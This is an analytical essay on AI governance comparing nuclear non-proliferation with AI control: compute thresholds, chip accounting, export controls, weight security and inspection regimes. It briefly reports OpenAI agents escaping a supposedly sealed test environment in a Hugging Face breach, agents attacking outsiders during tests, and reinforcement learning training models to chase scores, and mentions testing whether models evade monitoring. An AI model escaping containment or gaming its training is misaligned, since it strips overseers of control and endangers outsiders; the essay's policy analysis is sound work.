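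Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The models are also no longer the best. Still, people at OpenAI gave similar accounts of much newer systems. They said the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra came mostly from humans, though one researcher credited an agent with important suggestions.

Forecasters draw very different conclusions from this record. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had previously expected superintelligence to take at least most of a decade. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on November 13, Patel predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, in large part because AI had advanced so quickly in mathematics. Two weeks later, in a debate that Patel hosted, the researcher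 Ege Erdil gave a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median estimate for full automation was 2040. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent, and warns against plans that work only if it arrives then or only if it doesn't.

Mathematics is a good precedent for the parts of AI research where results can be scored, such as making a training program run faster. It is a weaker precedent for the rest, because a computer can check a proof in minutes, while a new idea about training may need weeks of testing on thousands of chips. Even by Erdil's figures, however, there is a one-in-five chance that a very large change will arrive in less time than the EU took to agree the AI Act.

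### When science outruns procurement

Defence planners have long assumed that science and weapons programmes advance at roughly the same pace. A paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designed the first atomic bombs, argues that AI is causing science to outpace weapons programmes (Help Net Security's *Los Alamos researchers warn AI may upend national security*). Armed forces buy systems to last 30 or 50 years, but a discovery could make those systems obsolete much sooner. The US Navy expects its new missile submarines to serve into the 2080s, so it has to design them now to evade whatever sensors its enemies might invent.

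The paper's examples vary in strength. AI weather models made gains that would have taken 20 years of hardware improvements, and forecasters could use the models immediately. AI also predicted nearly 400,000 new stable compounds, but nobody has yet made most of them in a laboratory, let alone built them into a weapon. An enemy would still have to procure and manufacture weapons that use such discoveries, so the discoveries threaten existing equipment less quickly than one might expect from the number of compounds.

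Nothing comparable slows AI down in cryptography. The Los Alamos researchers estimate that a team might need a year and millions of dollars to develop a new cryptographic approach, while AI agents could try tens of thousands of variants for a few hundred dollars. In 2022 the US government planned to move its systems to algorithms that resist quantum computers by 2035. OpenAI and Anthropic brought their own switch forward by several years after finding weaknesses in current algorithms, but a government with millions of devices, some of them in satellites and ships, can't easily do the same.

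The researchers recommend that national laboratories use large-scale computing to discover new threats before adversaries do, and that the government remove the procurement barriers that keep it from working closely with AI companies. This would give earlier warning, which is useful only if somebody can replace the vulnerable equipment. The programme would also create a stock of dangerous discoveries that spies would want to steal.

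### Harms that need many users and harms that need one

Slow adoption delays some dangers and has almost no effect on others.

| Harm | Who has to use AI | What mainly sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in at a hospital or power company | One attacker | Capability and price |
| Engineered epidemic | One small group with laboratory skills | Capability and practical work |
| Broken cryptography | One laboratory or spy agency | Capability |
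| Agents that attack outsiders during a test | One developer | Capability and the developer's precautions |
| Shift in the military balance | Armed forces and the industry behind them | Adoption |
| Many banks failing together because they rely on the same faulty model | Much of an industry | Adoption |

Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual change, which is most reassuring about the last two. For the others, slow adoption can even increase the danger, because defenders such as hospitals adopt AI more slowly than their attackers do.

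The people who could give early warning are scarce too. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that it struggles to hire enough researchers even though it has the money, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Governments could train more evaluators, and they could decide before an emergency who may order a hospital network offline or make a company stop an AI agent. An official who already has that power can use it within hours of an attack, but a legislature that starts work only then will probably need months to grant it.

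## Whether AI can be counted, contained and inspected

An official with the power to stop a dangerous AI project must still find out that it exists. Governments can often detect a nuclear weapons programme because a bomb needs a rare material that only a few kinds of facility can make. How much of nuclear policy would work for AI depends largely on whether AI has a similar bottleneck.

### How inspectors account for plutonium

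Countries get plutonium by reprocessing used reactor fuel, and highly enriched uranium by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. Klyman and Piliero (2024) point out in *AI and the A-bomb* that few states can do either on an industrial scale. They also say that reprocessing and enriching uranium to bomb grade have no peaceful purpose, but France, for example, reprocesses used fuel to make new fuel for power stations.

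The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) measures losses against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb. For plutonium this is 8 kg. For highly enriched uranium (at least 20 per cent uranium-235), it is the amount that contains 25 kg of uranium-235. The figures allow for waste during manufacture. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained about 6 kg of plutonium.

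The accounting works much like a shop's stocktaking. If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg and ships 200 kg, it should have 600 kg left. If inspectors measure 595 kg, the missing 5 kg is "material unaccounted for", which is less than a significant quantity.

At a large plant, ordinary measurement errors can exceed a significant quantity. If a reprocessing plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. In 2003 Japanese officials could not account for 206 kg of the almost 7 tonnes of plutonium processed at their Tokai plant over 25 years. They later attributed most of it to waste and radioactive decay. Inspectors therefore also use cameras and tamper-evident seals.

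Accounting also covers only what a state declares. During the 1980s inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme, which they uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War.

### What there is to count in AI

| Input | Can anyone count it? | Can outsiders see it? | Can a government withhold it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Yes, at the few factories that make the best ones | Rarely after the sale, unless someone keeps a register | Partly, since smugglers get some through |
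| Data centres | Yes, if they are large | They can see the building and its power supply, but not the work inside | Partly, through chip licences |
| Algorithms | No | Only if researchers publish them | Usually only for a while |
| Model weights | No, because copying a file leaves the original in place | No | Yes, until the owner publishes them or a thief copies them |
| Skilled people | Roughly | Often, from their publications and jobs | Rarely, in a free country |

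Chips are AI's closest equivalent to plutonium, according to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced chips, using machines from one Dutch company, ASML. The article predicts that this concentration will be temporary, because China has a strong incentive to catch up.

A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 100 days on 29,000 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip introduced in 2022. This assumes that each chip, which can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, averages 40 per cent of that speed during training. Inspectors could lose track of several hundred chips without missing a run of that size, whereas losing track of a few kilograms of plutonium could mean missing a bomb.

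Smugglers have moved more than a few hundred chips. In December 2025 US prosecutors described a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, or roughly 5,000 at about $30,000 each. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take more than a year and a half on that many chips, but one of 10²⁵ would take only about two months.

A data centre with 29,000 such chips uses roughly as much electricity as a small city, so it is hard to hide, but satellite images don't show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. The customers may also be in another country. Chinese laboratories have used Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing any. Since November 19, 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the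 law firm Morrison Foerster. Officials now have to know who is using a chip as well as where it is, but a customer can conceal its identity by using a reseller or divide its work among several providers.

Algorithms and people are much harder to withhold. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists without access to nuclear secrets to design a bomb, and within three years they had a credible design. Nuclear control survived because a design is harmless without fissile material. An AI algorithm is also of little use without chips, but a better algorithm reduces the number of chips needed, whereas no bomb design can reduce the plutonium needed to almost nothing.

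One engineer can take a great deal of knowledge to another country. A. Q. Khan worked for a Dutch contractor in the 1970s and took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan, which used them to help build its bomb. Pakistan still had to buy specialised parts abroad, which gave other governments some chance to notice. An AI researcher who moves to a company that already has chips may not need to buy anything.

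### The 10²⁶ threshold

Laws such as California's SB 53 use the number of training operations to pick out models that need extra scrutiny. The number is useful because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model.

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in SB 53. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports McCandlish as saying that relying on this threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. McCandlish thinks the lower threshold Anthropic now proposes, 10²⁵, may affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently.

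Lowering the threshold is fairly easy in a domestic law, since companies already know how much computing they use and can report it, but it makes a treaty much harder to verify. On the same assumptions as before, a run of 10²⁵ operations needs only 2,900 H100s for 100 days, so inspectors would have to look for data centres a tenth as large.

The threshold would also have to keep falling. If better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, a tenfold reduction would take about two years. The IAEA has used its 8 kg figure for decades. Some critics have long argued that it is too high, but physics sets a minimum amount of material for a bomb, and nobody knows of a comparable minimum for a dangerous AI model.

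Members of the online forum LessWrong disagreed about how bad this news was for international agreements. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) worried that projects too small to monitor could soon become dangerous, or already have. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" Claude models need not include the strongest ones, so the most dangerous abilities may still require more than 10²⁶ operations.

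Export controls on chips can still preserve a country's lead as algorithms become more efficient, because a country with ten times as many chips as its rival can use the same improved algorithms and stay ahead. The controls are much less reliable for keeping a specific ability, such as helping to design a pathogen, out of a rival's reach.

### Measuring the model instead

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested that companies agree on "common limits", based partly on a model's pretraining loss, and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning teaches it to write code or solve problems, and a lower loss means better prediction. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*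 (2026) but objected that loss leaves out what a model learns after pretraining.

IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports the OpenAI figures that Kaplan used. They illustrate the problem because the capability scores come from an index that Anthropic uses internally.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
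| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. It would also have encouraged companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which can train models to get high scores instead of doing what their developers want. Kaplan prefers to combine several measures, including tests of the finished model, direct tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and external auditors working inside the company.

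Testing a finished model shows more about its dangers than counting the operations used to train it, but testing comes later and requires access to the model. A government might therefore decide whom to inspect by how much computing power they use, then test their models to decide what to do about them.

### When the United States tried to control code

The 1990s fight over encryption is the closest precedent for controlling model weights, because encryption software and model weights are both files that can be copied. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad. Federal investigators pursued Zimmermann for about three years before dropping the case. Meanwhile, MIT Press published the program's source code as a book, because the export rules did not cover printed matter. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed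 code of a newer version and rebuilt the program from it.

Commercial software was easier to control, so American companies sold weaker versions abroad. These used 40-bit encryption keys, of which there are 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion. In 1995 a French student found one by trying possible keys for eight days on about 120 computers. The domestic version used 128-bit keys, which would have taken 2⁸⁸ times as long to search. The government abandoned most of the restrictions in 2000, but in 2015 researchers discovered that many websites still accepted export-grade encryption and that attackers could trick browsers into using it.

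This history is a good guide to what happens after someone publishes a model's weights. The Record reported in November that Chinese open-weight models are widespread in American business. The Republican chairs of two House committees named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as users, and warned that removing the models later would take years. Export controls were not designed to keep foreign files out, and a strict limit on American developers wouldn't stop American firms from using a Chinese model. The chairs want to bar such models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, which is feasible because the government can choose its own suppliers.

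The encryption precedent does not apply to weights that a company keeps private. Anyone who understood the published mathematics could write an encryption program on a home computer, but nobody can build a frontier model on one. People also needed a copy of an encryption program to use it, whereas millions of people use Claude without having its weights.

A model's size also gives its owner some protection. A trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fill about a terabyte. That fits on a pocket-sized drive, but if a company limits traffic leaving its computers to one megabyte a second, a thief would need more than 11 days to send the weights out. Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated clusters to make theft harder, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

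Keeping a model's weights secret delays competitors but does not stop them, because they can also imitate a model without stealing it. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Chinese companies learn from American models' answers and from efficiency gains that American laboratories have already proven. It estimates that these companies are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American work in this way.

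### Custody of weapons and custody of models

Rebecca Gibbons, writing in War on the Rocks, compares guarding AI models with what the US defence department calls "surety", which means keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under "positive control" so that nobody can steal them or launch them by mistake. The military does this through physical protection and technical systems to prevent unauthorised use. AI companies, by contrast, make money by distributing their products quickly and widely. Gibbons argues that advanced models need the same level of surety if they are as dangerous as some experts believe, but she doubts that this is possible. She cites the Hugging Face breach, in which OpenAI's agents got out of a supposedly sealed environment.

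The comparison is strongest for weights and for untested models. A company can guard the weights and still sell access to the model. Surety is harder to achieve for the model's behaviour, because a warhead in storage does nothing and never tries to escape, while an agent has to act to be useful. Gibbons recommends stricter standards for test environments and, for more capable models, delays before release and limits on recursive self-improvement.

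Klyman and Piliero say the United States shared the permissive action link, a coded lock that prevents unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon, with the Soviet Union. A state has good reason to want its enemy's weapons locked. An equivalent safeguard for AI would have to keep working even when a hostile user controls the model, and people can cheaply retrain an open-weight model to remove its safeguards.

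### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the Soviet Union and the United States were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, but Washington wanted seven. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, and visiting inspectors might spy. The treaty the two countries signed that year did not cover underground tests, the only kind that required such inspections.

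In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government would accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. Daley applies the lesson to an imagined agreement in which the United States and China must announce any training run above a set size. Companies and cloud providers would keep tamper-evident records of how they used their chips. A jointly run secretariat would compare these records with chip inventories and ask for access if something looked wrong.

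Such an agreement would give warning of large runs but not limit them, so both sides would commit to less than under a cap on AI. Even so, Daley expects the problems of verification to make one another worse. More access gives inspectors more assurance but also reveals more secrets. Restricting access leaves doubts, which domestic opponents of the agreement can use to demand more access. Better AI tools would help inspectors catch cheating, but also infer secrets from the same records.

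Some chips might eventually prove how much computing work they had done without revealing the training method. Inspectors could then check whether all the work was accounted for, as they do for plutonium, though with similar margins of error. In a data centre with 100,000 H100s, 1 per cent of a year's work is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, so records that left 1 per cent unexplained could hide a training run above Anthropic's proposed threshold. Training might also be hard to tell from ordinary use, because in reinforcement learning a model spends much of its time producing answers, as it does for customers.

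Seismology did improve. In 2006 an international network detected North Korea's first nuclear test, which had a yield of less than a thousand tons of TNT. But the comprehensive test ban treaty, opened for signature in 1996, has not come into force, and the US Senate rejected it in 1999. Better detection helps only governments that want an agreement. Daley accepts this and adds that a country expecting a lasting monopoly from its lead in AI would have no incentive to warn its rival.

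### What private ownership changes

Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable machine-learning models produced by companies in 2023 and two produced by governments. A president who promised a foreign rival to limit AI would be agreeing to restrict what companies own, and would need laws to make them comply.

Privately owned facilities can be inspected. Since 1997, international inspectors have visited privately owned chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, with procedures for protecting trade secrets. But most chemical companies have little to lose from a ban on nerve gas, while an AI company would have to give inspectors access to the product on which its value depends.

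Without inspectors, the public has to take a company's word. In November Anthropic said it was delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or will see when training begins. The blog does credit one outside check, which is that Anthropic had mentioned a delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. That makes the delay more believable, but securities law protects investors and sets no standard for model safety.

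Companies can also resist a government, for better or worse. Gibbons recounts that the defence department labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute about using its models for autonomous weapons and surveillance. Courts found this unlawful. An official who controlled the model directly would not have needed the company's agreement. In the podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is more urgent than building international frameworks. Domestic governance is probably also a precondition for those frameworks, since a state can't open its companies to foreign inspectors if it has no legal power to inspect them itself.

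### How well nuclear control really worked

A September 2026 article in *Foreign Affairs* argued that people who want to copy nuclear governance for AI misjudge both technologies. According to Minval.az's Russian translation, states can track nuclear material far better than the components of AI, and AI has many more uses. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA* adds in its summary that people can copy, transfer and adapt AI models.

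The history is the more original part of the article. Countries often gave up or never built the bomb for reasons other than inspections and treaties. South Korea and Taiwan ended their programmes under heavy American pressure, including a threat to withdraw military support. The cost deterred Sweden and Switzerland. Argentina and Brazil changed course after becoming democracies, and South Africa dismantled six finished warheads as apartheid ended. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea were determined to have nuclear weapons and got them. China and France, which already had them, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1992.

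The article also attributes the long absence of nuclear war partly to luck. During the Cuban missile crisis a Soviet submarine came close to firing a nuclear torpedo. An American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and the fighters sent to escort it home carried nuclear weapons.

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Herzog, 2025) takes a more favourable view, crediting a "robust nonproliferation regime" with holding the number of nuclear states to nine. Both accounts can be partly right. American pressure worked better because inspectors could check whether South Korea had kept its word, and nine is far fewer than Kennedy feared. Nuclear control was never airtight, which also weakens the objection that control of AI must be airtight to be worthwhile.

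However, the article's examples also show that the United States would have less leverage in controlling AI. It could threaten to stop defending South Korea, but it can't make a comparable threat to China. It has the most influence over countries that want to buy American chips. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has proposed a similar bargain on a larger scale, in which only states with adequate domestic rules could have powerful chips.

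### Whether chips still buy time

Even AI Frontiers accepts that export controls can delay competitors, and says the question is how to use the time. Some evidence suggests the delay is real. The Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to chips in overseas data centres, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times. ChinaTalk argues that the United States could slow its own development somewhat without losing its lead, because each step up in capability takes several times more computing and China is short of chips.

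Chips also matter after training. A country that trained a strong model on a small, hidden cluster would need far more chips to run millions of copies for research or hacking. This is a good reason to keep watching large data centres even if training one day needs few chips.

Counting chips is therefore most promising against projects that need many of them, such as a state's attempt to automate AI research. It offers little protection against a criminal group with an open-weight model. Two servers with eight H100s apiece have enough combined memory to hold a trillion weights, and no inspectorate could watch everyone who buys or rents two servers.
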